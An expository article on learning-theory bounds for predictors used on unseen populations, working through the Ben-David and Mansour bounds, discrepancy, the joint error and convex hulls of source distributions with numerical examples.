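# Domain-generalization bounds, the convex hull of the training distributions, and error in unseen populations

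## What changes when a predictor is used on a population it was not trained on?

A domain-generalization bound is a proved upper limit on the error of a predictor in a population that supplied none of its training data. Such bounds belong to learning theory, which studies how much a finite sample of examples can reveal about unseen ones. Its standard theorems assume that training examples and later examples come from the same distribution. Work on learning across domains drops that assumption and must replace it with another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which extended a 2006 conference paper, and *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) supplied much of the groundwork.

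Suppose a team trains a model to recognise pneumonia using chest X-rays and diagnoses from several hospitals, and another hospital then adopts it. The new hospital's patients may be older, its scanner may be newer, and its radiologists may be stricter about what they call pneumonia. How well does the error rate at the original hospitals predict the error rate at the new one?

Published tests have found both worse and slightly better performance on new populations, and a useful theory has to allow for both. In *NeuroPlast*, a chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou classified 97.9% of images from its own cohort correctly, but only 79.5% of images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases there, but it also flagged about four in ten of the normal images. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested several models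 on images from outside their training data, and every one did worse. Their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, fell by 0.12 on average. In *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test*, however, models trained on blood tests from eight hospitals did slightly better on two further hospitals than in cross-validation.

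### Domains, risk and the training rule

Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with a labelling rule f. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, f(x) is the probability that input x has the label "yes". Labels can be random, so if seven in ten patients with exactly the same X-ray have pneumonia, f(x) is 0.7 for that X-ray. The source domain, S, supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain, T, is where the predictor is used.

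A predictor, or hypothesis, h assigns a label to every input. A loss function measures how bad each mistake is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk R_S(h) is the expected loss of h on a newly drawn example from the source population S. With 0-1 loss, it is the error rate over that whole population. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but the team can compute the training error R̂_S(h), which is the average loss on its m examples.

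The team must also choose in advance which predictors to consider, for instance all decision trees up to a certain depth. This set is called the hypothesis class H. The usual training rule picks the member of H with the lowest training error, and its standard name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM (Sutherland, 2025, *Statistical Learning Theory*). With several hospitals, the rule runs on the pooled records, and "source-risk minimisation" describes it better. The pooled records then behave like a sample from one distribution S, a mixture of the hospitals' distributions, each weighted by that hospital's share of the records.

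### The guarantee for one distribution

A low training error could be luck. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, proves a limit on that luck for a class with finitely many predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every h in H satisfies

|R_S(h) − R̂_S(h)| ≤ √( (log|H| + log(2/δ)) / 2m ),

where |H| is the number of predictors and log is the natural logarithm. Take 1,000 candidate predictors, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, so that δ = 0.05. The two logarithms are 6.91 and 3.69. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00053, and the square root of that is about 0.023. A model that errs on 4% of the training records therefore errs on at most 6.3% of patients in the population behind those records, unless the sample was one of the unlucky one in twenty.

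The first of the proof's two steps considers a single predictor h, fixed before looking at any data. Its losses on the m records are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value R_S(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent quantities, the probability that their average differs from R_S(h) by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2mε²).

That does not yet cover the predictor the team ends up with, because the team chose it after looking at the records, and one of the 1,000 candidates may fit them well by chance. The losses of a predictor chosen this way are no longer independent of one another (Sutherland, 2025, *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*). The solution is to make the statement hold for all candidates at once. The probability that at least one candidate's error on the records differs from its expected error by more than ε is no larger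 than the sum of the individual probabilities (the "union bound"), so it is at most 2|H|·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

Having many candidates widens the gap only modestly. The gap would be 0.014 for one predictor fixed in advance, 0.023 for a thousand candidates, and 0.030 for a million. Four times as many examples halve the gap. For large neural networks, though, simply counting candidates no longer gives a useful bound. Sutherland calculates that a 100-megabyte network would need about 28 billion examples for this kind of argument to show, with probability only one half, that it is within 20 percentage points of the best network of that size. Sharper measures of the size of H improve the same term.

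The assumption about test data enters in the first step. The training average settles around R_S(h) because the records come from S. If future patients come from S too, R_S(h) is also the error rate among them. If they come from T, the inequality remains true, but it concerns the wrong population. The difference between the error at the new hospital and the error on the training records splits into two parts:

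R_T(h) − R̂_S(h) = [R_T(h) − R_S(h)] + [R_S(h) − R̂_S(h)].

More source data shrinks the second bracket but not the first. Increasing the number of records from 10,000 to a million reduces the second bracket from 0.023 to 0.0023. If a predictor has 5% error at the source and 30% at the target, more source records will only give a more precise estimate of the 5%.

Source data can also fail to distinguish between predictors that give different results on the target population. Sutherland describes a data set that lists each person's height twice, in metres and in inches. A predictor that uses the metres and one that uses the inches, converted to metres, agree on every person in it. Suppose the clerks at a new hospital leave the inches field at zero. The two predictors now disagree on everyone, and we could not have learned which to prefer from the old records, however many we had.

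### What can differ between two hospitals

A domain consists of a distribution of inputs and a labelling rule, and either can change without the other. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes. A new hospital sees different patients, but a given X-ray means the same thing as it did before. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives differences in age, sex, diet and genetics as examples. The labelling rule can also change, so that the same image would receive a different label. The same paper lists centres that use different grading scales, or where trainees label images in place of senior radiologists. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) adds changed diagnostic criteria, and ranks this "concept shift" as the most severe kind of shift.

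Covariate shift is the milder of the two, but it can still raise the error rate. Suppose the model does worse on older patients, and suppose that within each age group the patients and the labelling rule are the same at both places:

| Age group | Share at source | Share at target | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| 60 and over | 20% | 50% | 12% |

The source risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. The target risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%. The risk rises because the new hospital has a larger share of the patients on whom the model makes more errors. The model and the meaning of each image are unchanged.

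Covariate shift preserves the best possible answer for each input. If H is rich enough to contain that answer everywhere, and the source data cover every kind of input that occurs at the target, a predictor that does well on the source can also do well on the target. If H is too simple, the best predictor in H depends on where most inputs fall, and a common correction gives extra weight to source examples that are more typical of the target. Coverage is the harder condition to meet. Castro and colleagues note that there is no guarantee for kinds of variation missing from the training data, and reweighting cannot help there because the source has no such examples to reweight.

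A change in the labelling rule can greatly increase a model's error without changing the inputs. In the extreme case, the images at the new hospital are exactly the same as at the source, but every label is reversed. A model with 4% error at the source then has 96% error at the new hospital. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for such changes without explicit assumptions about how they arise, and suggest that part of the data may need relabelling.

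Real shifts do not always change only the inputs or only the labelling rule. In "label shift", the disease becomes rarer while sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, but this still changes the labelling rule. Suppose a shadow appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Where half the patients are sick, a patient with the shadow is sick with probability 90%; where one in a hundred is sick, the probability is about 8%. New scanners are also hard to classify. Abdelsamea and colleagues list them under covariate shift, whereas Castro and colleagues treat them separately as "acquisition shift". The separate category seems safer, because a new scanner can change the rule from images to diagnoses even when the patients and doctors are the same. If it brightens every image, a shade that used to indicate fluid in the lung may now indicate healthy tissue.

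How much of this the team can detect depends on what data it has from the new hospital. In domain adaptation it has some target data, typically images without diagnoses, while in domain generalization it has none. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to distinguish the two fields. With unlabelled images, the team can detect a change in the inputs but not the hospital that reverses every label, because its images are the same. In domain generalization the team cannot detect even a change in the inputs at training time, and any guarantee must rest on an assumption about how the target relates to the sources, for example that it is a mixture of them and so lies in their convex hull.

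### Total variation distance and the crude bound

The remaining task is to limit the first bracket, R_T(h) − R_S(h). The most direct way is to measure how far apart the two input distributions are. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(S,T) = sup over events A of |S(A) − T(A)|,

where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. With only two outcomes the calculation is immediate. The source gives "under 60" a probability of 0.8 and the target gives it 0.5, a difference of 0.3. For "60 and over" the difference is again 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. Identical distributions have distance 0, and distributions that never produce the same input have distance 1.

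In the age example, the risk rose by 3 points, which is the 0.3 of probability that moved times the 10-point difference in error rate between the groups. The risk could have risen by at most 0.3, because a probability of error lies between 0 and 1. This would happen with a model that is always right on the under-60s and always wrong on the rest. Therefore, under covariate shift with 0-1 loss, R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + TV(S,T).

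Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues also allows the labelling rule to change from f_S to f_T. In the notation used here it reads

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2·TV(S,T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }.

E_S and E_T are averages over source inputs and target inputs. The proof uses a hypothetical population of source patients whose diagnoses follow the target's rule. Moving from the source to this population changes only the labels, which raises the error by at most E_S|f_S − f_T|, the average disagreement between the rules. Moving from there to the target changes only the patients, which raises the error by at most the distance between the input distributions. The hypothetical population could equally consist of target patients with the source's labels, which gives E_T|f_S − f_T|, and the theorem uses the smaller average. The factor 2 can be dropped, because it arises from adding the increases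 and the decreases in probability in the last step of the proof, although only one of the two can raise the error.

For the hospital with more older patients, the theorem gives a target error of at most 4% + 2 × 30% = 64%. Without the factor of 2, the limit is 34%. The true error is 7%, so both limits are correct, but neither would help anyone decide whether to use the model. If the new hospital also used criteria under which 2% of the source patients would get a different diagnosis, each limit would rise by at most 2 points. If the distance were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the theorem's limit would be 104%, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

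Ben-David and colleagues identify two defects in the distance. The first is practical, since finite samples do not give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. For example, two collections of high-resolution X-rays will almost never have an image in common, even if they come from the same hospital, so a naive comparison of the samples returns a distance of 1 when the true distance is 0. Smoothing the data or sorting them into coarse groups can help, but both require assumptions about the distributions that are not part of the theorem.

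The second defect is that total variation takes the largest difference over all events, including events that do not affect the predictions of any model in H. This defect would remain even if the team knew both distributions exactly. Suppose every image from the source has a small mark in one corner and no image from the target does. The distance is then 1 and the bound is vacuous. But if every predictor in H ignores that corner, and the images are otherwise alike, the target error equals the source error. Mansour and colleagues observe that this kind of distance can be large even in favourable cases. Their opening remark that "there can be no hope for generalization" when the distributions substantially differ is therefore too strong if taken literally.

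With 0-1 loss and an unchanged, non-random labelling rule, the change in a predictor's risk from the source distribution S to the target distribution T is exactly the change in the probability of the region where it is wrong. That region is unknown because the true labels at the target are unknown, but one can consider every region on which two predictors in the class H disagree. The largest change in probability over those regions is the discrepancy between S and T, which can be estimated from finite samples when H is not too complex. Bounds that use the discrepancy need another quantity to account for the unknown labels, such as the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target risk that any single predictor in H achieves.

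## How do the classical bounds relate error on the source to error on the target?

Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues uses the discrepancy in place of the total variation distance, and the joint error λ to account for the unknown labels. Without its allowance for sampling error, the bound is

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + disc(S,T) + λ.

The bound holds for every predictor h in H, however it was trained. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues had already stated it in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, with a small correction to the 2006 theorem.

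### The proof

For two predictors h and g, let R_S(h, g) be the probability that they give different labels to an input from the source, and let R_T(h, g) be the same probability for the target. Neither quantity involves any true labels. The discrepancy is

disc(S,T) = sup over h and g in H of |R_S(h, g) − R_T(h, g)|,

and the joint error is

λ = min over g in H of [R_S(g) + R_T(g)].

Let h* be the predictor that attains this minimum. The proof uses h* only to relate the source's labels to the target's, so we don't need to find it.

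The proof relies on the triangle inequality for errors. If h gives an input the wrong label, then either h* gives it the wrong label too, or h and h* differ on it. Similarly, if h and h* differ on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The bound follows in four steps:

1. R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*), by the triangle inequality on the target.
2. R_T(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h, h*) + disc(S,T), because h and h* are one of the pairs over which the discrepancy takes the largest difference.
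3. R_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*), by the triangle inequality on the source.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 into step 1 gives R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + disc(S,T) + R_S(h*) + R_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

The move from one population to the other happens in step 2, which compares two known functions on unlabelled inputs, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate the discrepancy. The labels enter only through the errors of h and h*.

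### A worked example with thresholds

Suppose each patient has a single test score between 0 and 1, and H contains every rule of the form "ill if the score is at least t". The correct threshold is 0.5 in both populations. Source scores are uniform on [0, 1]. The new hospital sees no patients with scores below 0.25, so target scores are uniform on [0.25, 1]. The team has learned a threshold of 0.6.

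The learned rule is wrong for scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Its error rate is the probability of that interval, which is 0.10 on the source and 0.10/0.75, or 0.133, on the target.

Two thresholds disagree exactly on the scores between them, so for this class the discrepancy is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any interval. The interval from 0 to 0.25 has probability 0.25 at the source and 0 at the target, and no interval gives a larger difference. The joint error is 0 because the threshold 0.5 has no error in either population. The bound is therefore 0.10 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.35, about two and a half times the true target error.

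All of the slack comes from step 2. The learned and the correct threshold disagree on 0.10 of the source and 0.133 of the target, a difference of 0.033. The proof replaces this with 0.25, the difference for the worst pair of thresholds, 0 and 0.25, neither of which interests the team. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) make this criticism in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, where they point out that the worst pair may contain no predictor that the learning algorithm would ever consider.

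A simple improvement is to fix h as the learned predictor and take the largest difference over g alone. The proof still holds because step 2 only compares h with h*. In the example, the worst g is the threshold 1, which disagrees with the threshold 0.6 on 0.40 of the source and 0.533 of the target. The difference is 0.133, so the bound falls from 0.35 to 0.233. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, calls the largest difference with h fixed the disparity discrepancy.

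*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg that turns this idea into a calculation for neural networks. The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic's disagreement with h on the target, minus its disagreement on the source, replaces the discrepancy. The resulting bound is valid only if this difference is at least as large as it would be with h* in place of the critic, which training cannot guarantee. Mishra and Liu found that the critic tends to disagree too much where the two populations overlap. Discounting disagreement there tightened the bounds on several real data sets, and they remained reliable.

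### H-divergence, HΔH-divergence and the factor of one half

Ben-David and colleagues write the theorem with a differently scaled measure. They first define the H-divergence,

d_H(S,T) = 2 · sup over h in H of |S(h = 1) − T(h = 1)|,

where S(h = 1) is the probability that h answers "yes" on a source input. They then form a new class, HΔH, from the disagreements within H. Each member of HΔH answers "yes" exactly where some pair of predictors in H give different labels. The HΔH-divergence is the same formula applied to this new class:

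d_HΔH(S,T) = 2 · sup over h and g in H of |R_S(h, g) − R_T(h, g)| = 2 · disc(S,T).

The factor of 2 is a convention that matches the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The theorem uses ½·d_HΔH in place of disc in the formula above, so the ½ cancels the 2.

Replacing HΔH with H can make the bound false. With the same threshold rules and uniform source, suppose target scores are uniform on [0.25, 0.75]. Half the H-divergence is then 0.25, because the rule "at least 0.25" labels 75% of the source and all of the target "yes", and no other threshold gives a larger gap. But the thresholds 0.25 and 0.75 disagree on half of the source and all of the target, so the discrepancy is 0.5. If 0.25 is the correct threshold and 0.75 the learned one, the source error is 0.5 and the target error is 1. Adding half the H-divergence to the source error gives only 0.75, which is less than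 the target error. Adding the discrepancy gives exactly 1. The discrepancy bound was loose in the earlier example, but no generally valid improvement could lower it here.

### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

The discrepancy has a practical interpretation in terms of how well a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. Take equally many unlabelled inputs from each population, mark each one with the population it came from, and look for the member of HΔH that best predicts the mark. Suppose it takes a fraction a of the source inputs for target inputs and a fraction b of the target inputs for source inputs. The region it calls "target" then contains a fraction a of the source and 1 − b of the target, a difference of 1 − (a + b). The best classifier makes this difference as large as possible. If e is its average error rate, (a + b)/2, the estimated discrepancy is therefore

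1 − 2e,

provided that exchanging a classifier's two answers always gives another classifier in the class. A classifier that does no better than a coin has e = 0.5, so the discrepancy is 0. A perfect one has e = 0, and the discrepancy is 1. In the first threshold example, the best classifier calls every score below 0.25 "source" and every other score "target". It misjudges 75% of the source inputs and none of the target inputs. Its average error is 0.375, and 1 − 0.75 gives back the discrepancy of 0.25.

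Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, so Ben-David and colleagues train a linear classifier on a smoother loss and use its error instead. Their estimate of the divergence can be too low, because the trained classifier may not be the best in H, and the best in H may separate the populations less well than the best in HΔH. The theorem requires an upper limit on the divergence, but this procedure gives only a lower one. If a classifier easily separates the two hospitals' images, that is good evidence of a large discrepancy, but failure to separate them is much weaker evidence of a small one, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

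The estimate can still help rank possible sources. Blitzer and colleagues tested this on the task of classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. With clothing reviews as the target, their estimated distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books. For the same number of labelled reviews, the more distant sources gave higher error on clothing. These distances would be useless as numerical limits on the error rate, since the distance for books alone exceeds the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss.

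### The sampling term

With its allowance for finite samples, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½·d̂_HΔH + 4·√( (2d·log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

Here d̂_HΔH is the divergence between two samples of m′ unlabelled inputs, one from each population, and d is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which H can give every possible combination of labels, and it replaces the number of candidates used for finite classes. The threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single score either "ill" or "healthy", but can never label the lower of two scores "ill" and the higher "healthy". The theorem has 2d rather than d because, by the argument of Ben-David and colleagues, the class of disagreements can be up to twice as complex as H.

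For the threshold rules with 10,000 inputs from each hospital and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.19. With a million from each, it is 0.023. The proof would allow a 2 in place of the 4, because the bound halves the divergence and therefore its sampling error too. Richer classes need far more data. The review classifiers of Ben-David and colleagues use 1,600 word features and have a VC dimension of 1,601. With 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each product, the most in their data, the sampling term would be about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million reviews for each product. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they have far too little data for the theorem to give meaningful numbers, and they test only whether its general pattern holds.

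The theorem also contains the true source risk R_S(h), which the team must estimate from its labelled records. Estimating it adds a term for estimation error, as in a bound for a single distribution.

### When the discrepancy is far smaller than total variation

In the first threshold example, the total variation distance is also 0.25, so the discrepancy brings no gain. The gain can be very large when the two populations differ in ways that H cannot detect. For example, suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 equal cells. The source is again uniform, but the target's mass is spread evenly over every second cell.

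The empty cells together have probability 0.5 at the source and 0 at the target, so the total variation distance is 0.5. But two thresholds can disagree only on a single interval. Any two neighbouring cells have a total probability of 0.02 under both the source and the target, so a long interval has almost the same probability under both, and any difference comes from the cells at its ends. The largest difference over all intervals is 0.01, for example on one empty cell, so the discrepancy is 0.01.

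If the learned threshold is 0.6 and the correct threshold is 0.5, the discrepancy bound is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. The true target error is 0.10, because five of the ten cells between 0.5 and 0.6 are full and each has probability 0.02. The total variation bound is 0.60, or 1.10 with the unnecessary factor of 2 in Theorem 1.

The small discrepancy depends on the threshold class as much as on the two populations. If H also contained the rules "ill if the score lies in an empty cell" and "always healthy", those two rules would disagree exactly on the empty cells, and the discrepancy would rise to 0.5. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) illustrate the same effect in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* with source and target points mixed together in a plane. A linear classifier fails to tell the two sets of points apart, but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well.

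A larger class therefore involves a trade-off. Adding predictors to H can only lower λ, because H then has more candidates for a good joint predictor, but it can also only raise the discrepancy, because more pairs might disagree. If H contains every possible predictor, every event is the set of inputs on which some pair disagrees, so the discrepancy equals the total variation distance, the crude measure it was meant to improve on.

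### Discrepancy for other losses

The results of Ben-David and colleagues concern yes-or-no labels. Mansour and colleagues extend the discrepancy to predictors that return numbers, such as a dose or a blood pressure. For a loss function L it is

disc(S,T) = max over h and g in H of |E_S L(h(x), g(x)) − E_T L(h(x), g(x))|.

With 0-1 loss, this is the discrepancy already defined. More generally, R_S(h, g) denotes the expected loss between h and g.

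For example, let H contain the lines h(x) = w·x with slopes w between 0 and 1, and let the loss be the absolute difference. Two lines with slopes w and v differ by |w − v|·x, so their expected difference is |w − v| times the mean input. Since |w − v| is at most 1, the discrepancy is the difference between the two populations' means. For the uniform populations on [0, 1] and [0.25, 1], the means are 0.5 and 0.625, so the discrepancy is 0.125. Two populations with the same mean would have discrepancy 0 for this class, however else they differed. This doesn't matter here, because the expected difference between any two predictors in H would be the same in both populations. This cannot happen with much richer classes. Cortes and colleagues note that with a Gaussian kernel, which gives predictors flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, a discrepancy of 0 under standard regression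 losses means that the two distributions are identical.

To estimate the discrepancy from samples, Mansour and colleagues use the Rademacher complexity of H, which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. For inputs x₁, …, x_m, attach a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, to each one, and find the predictor whose values line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average result over all choices of signs:

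ℛ_S(H) = (2/m) · E_σ [ sup over h in H of |Σᵢ σᵢ·h(xᵢ)| ].

Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the actual sample, so it can be small when the data happen to be easy for the class. For absolute loss with values up to M, and with m source inputs and n target inputs, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the true discrepancy exceeds the one between the samples by at most

4·(ℛ_S(H) + ℛ_T(H)) + 3M·( √(log(4/δ)/2m) + √(log(4/δ)/2n) ).

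For the lines above, with 10,000 inputs from each population and 95% confidence, the complexity part is about 0.08 and the rest is about 0.09. They add up to 0.17, which is more than the discrepancy of 0.125 that the team wants to measure. A hundred times as many inputs would reduce the sum to 0.017. A better constant would reportedly halve the complexity part.

### Mansour and colleagues' Theorem 8

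The older bound uses a single stepping stone, h*, which has to do reasonably well in both populations. Theorem 8 of Mansour and colleagues uses two. Let h*_S be the predictor in H with the lowest source risk and h*_T the one with the lowest target risk. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, every h in H satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*_T) + R_S(h, h*_S) + disc(S,T) + R_S(h*_S, h*_T).

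The 0-1 loss and the absolute loss meet the condition. The squared loss does not, because the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

The proof passes through the best target predictor:

1. R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*_T) + R_T(h, h*_T), by the triangle inequality on the target.
2. R_T(h, h*_T) ≤ R_S(h, h*_T) + disc(S,T), by the definition of the discrepancy.
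3. R_S(h, h*_T) ≤ R_S(h, h*_S) + R_S(h*_S, h*_T), by the triangle inequality on the source.

The printed proof instead compares h with h*_S on the target before switching to the source, so its bound contains R_T(h*_S, h*_T), the disagreement between the two best predictors on target inputs. The theorem has their disagreement on source inputs. Both versions are true, but the printed steps prove only the one with R_T.

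The term R_T(h*_T) is the lowest target error that any predictor in H can reach, even with perfect target data. The other three terms limit how much the target error of h can exceed it. If the two populations have discrepancy 0 and share the same best predictor, the bound becomes R_T(h*_T) + R_S(h, h*_T), as expected for a single distribution. The older bound does not simplify this way because it counts the best predictor's unavoidable errors more than once.

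### Why neither bound dominates

Mansour and colleagues show the difference with an extreme case, in which H contains a single predictor h and both populations have the same labelling rule. With only one predictor there can be no disagreement, so the discrepancy is 0 and their theorem gives R_T(h), which is exact. The older bound gives R_S(h) + λ, which equals 2·R_S(h) + R_T(h). This is at least three times the target risk whenever the source risk is at least as large as the target risk (the paper prints this condition the wrong way round). If both error rates are 0.35, the older bound is 1.05, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

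The same thing happens in more realistic settings when labels are noisy. If a random 20% of patients in both populations of the first threshold example receive the wrong diagnosis in the records, the best possible threshold is still 0.5, but its error rate is 0.20 in each population, so λ is 0.40. The learned threshold has a source error of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The older bound is 0.26 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.91. Theorem 8 gives 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.55, because it includes the noise only once. The true target error is 0.28.

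The opposite happens when the best target predictor does badly at the source but another predictor does well in both. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.5 at the source and 0.8 at the target, and only 1% of target patients have scores between those values. Source scores are uniform, and the other 99% of target scores are uniform over the remaining range. The team has learned the threshold 0.5, which makes no errors at the source and 1% at the target, so λ is 0.01. The discrepancy is 0.29, since the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 has probability 0.30 at the source and 0.01 at the target. The older bound is 0 + 0.29 + 0.01 = 0.30. In Theorem 8, the two best predictors are the thresholds 0.5 and 0.8, which disagree on 30% of the source, so the bound is 0 + 0 + 0.29 + 0.30 = 0.59.

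| Case | True target error | Bound of Ben-David and colleagues | Bound of Mansour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold, no noise | 0.133 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Same threshold, 20% of labels wrong | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Different thresholds, few patients between them | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) likewise describes the newer bound as one that *can* be tighter.

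Mohri's later lecture slides on domain adaptation strengthen the theorem of Mansour and colleagues by allowing any two predictors in H as stepping stones and choosing the pair that gives the smallest total. By the triangle inequality, nothing is lost if the two are the same predictor g, so the stronger bound simplifies to

R_T(h) ≤ disc(S,T) + min over g in H of [R_S(h, g) + R_T(g)].

Choosing g = h* shows that the stronger bound never exceeds the older one, and choosing g = h*_T shows that it never exceeds the bound in Theorem 8. But g may also be h itself, and the inequality then reads R_T(h) ≤ disc(S,T) + R_T(h), which is trivially true and useless for estimating R_T(h). The stronger bound is therefore never more than the discrepancy above the true target error, but the team cannot compute it without knowing target errors.

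### Why λ is an assumption

The joint error λ contains R_T(h*), the error of some predictor on target labels that the team does not have. Source data provide only a lower limit on λ, which is the lowest source risk in H. They provide no useful upper limit, and unlabelled target data do not help either. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a team with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source predictor.

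The hospital that reverses every diagnosis shows how much the bound can depend on λ. Its images have the same distribution as the source's, so the discrepancy is 0. Every predictor is right at one hospital exactly where it is wrong at the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and λ is 1. For a model with 4% source error, the bound is 0.04 + 0 + 1 = 1.04, while the true target error is 0.96. At a hospital with the same images and unchanged labels, λ would be at most 0.08 and the bound at most 0.12. The team cannot tell from its source records and unlabelled images which bound applies.

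A large λ is more than a weakness of the proof. By definition, R_S(h) + R_T(h) is at least λ for every h in H, so

R_T(h) ≥ λ − R_S(h).

With λ = 1 and a source error of 0.04, the target error must be at least 0.96, and it is exactly 0.96. A predictor that does well on the source must then do badly on the target. Blitzer and colleagues observe that source data can still be informative when the labels are reversed, since a team that knew of the reversal could swap the model's answers. But training on source labels alone will not reveal the reversal.

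Less extreme label changes cause the same difficulty. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives examples in which a classifier fails on the target despite a low HΔH-divergence, because the balance between the classes affects the labelling rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, similarly notes that no learner trained only on the source can guarantee a low error on inputs the source never produces if their labels could be anything.

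Having the same labelling rule in both populations does not guarantee a small λ. Suppose patients in both populations are ill if their score is between 0.4 and 0.6. Source scores are uniform on [0, 0.5] and target scores are uniform on [0.5, 1]. The rule "ill if the score is at least 0.4" makes no errors on the source but is wrong for 80% of the target. The threshold rule with the lowest combined error calls everyone healthy. It is wrong for 20% of each population, so λ is 0.4. λ can be 0 only if a single predictor in H matches the labels in both populations.

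In practice, researchers usually assume that λ is small and give a reason. For product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues argue that one good classifier for all products probably exists, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same everywhere. They therefore leave λ out of their calculation. Mishra and Liu acknowledge that λ depends on target labels, but assume that both populations share a labelling function, which sets λ to 0 in their framework. *Euclid's Gift* (2025) trains vision-language models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning. It drops λ on the expectation that larger models and more data will produce a predictor with negligible error on both kinds of task.

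The argument about reviews rests on knowledge of how people write, which we can at least discuss and partly check. The argument about larger models is weaker support for the bound. A more flexible class may well contain an excellent joint predictor, but it also contains more pairs of predictors that agree on geometry problems and disagree on spatial ones, so the discrepancy may grow as λ shrinks. Training also might not find the joint predictor. The bound would still cover whatever predictor training did find, but with the larger discrepancy.

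Putting the labels into the discrepancy removes λ from the bound. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) uses a labelled discrepancy, the largest value of R_T(h) − R_S(h) over all h in H. The target risk is then at most the source risk plus this discrepancy. In the first threshold example, the discrepancy is 0.167 and the bound is 0.267 instead of 0.35. But like λ, the labelled discrepancy depends on labels from both populations, and Cortes and colleagues say that an equivalent measure cannot be estimated for this reason.

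Most classical bounds include a term that nobody can estimate without target labels. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes the adaptation bounds it reviews as a trade-off between the source risk, a distance between the source and target inputs, and a term of this kind. Redko and colleagues list 24 groups of bounds in their survey and mark such a term in 16. The exceptions include results for several sources that replace λ with the assumption that the target is a mixture of the sources.

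## What is guaranteed when the target is a mixture of the sources?

If the target is a mixture of the source populations, any predictor's error on the target is a weighted average of its errors on the sources. A team can estimate the resulting bound from labelled source records alone, and the bound has no discrepancy or joint-error term.

### The convex hull of distributions

Suppose there are k source hospitals, and let D_i(x, y) be the probability that a random patient at hospital i has input x and label y. A mixture of the sources is a distribution of the form

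D_w(x, y) = w₁·D₁(x, y) + … + w_k·D_k(x, y),

where the weights w_i are non-negative and sum to 1. To draw a patient from the mixture, pick hospital i with probability w_i, then pick a random patient from that hospital. The convex hull of the sources is the set of all such mixtures.

For example, suppose 20% of patients at one source hospital and 60% at another are aged 60 or over, and that within each age group, patients and their labels are distributed the same way at every hospital. A hospital where 40% of patients are in the older group is then an equal mixture of the two sources. A hospital where 70% are in the older group lies outside the convex hull, even though the sources include every kind of patient it treats.

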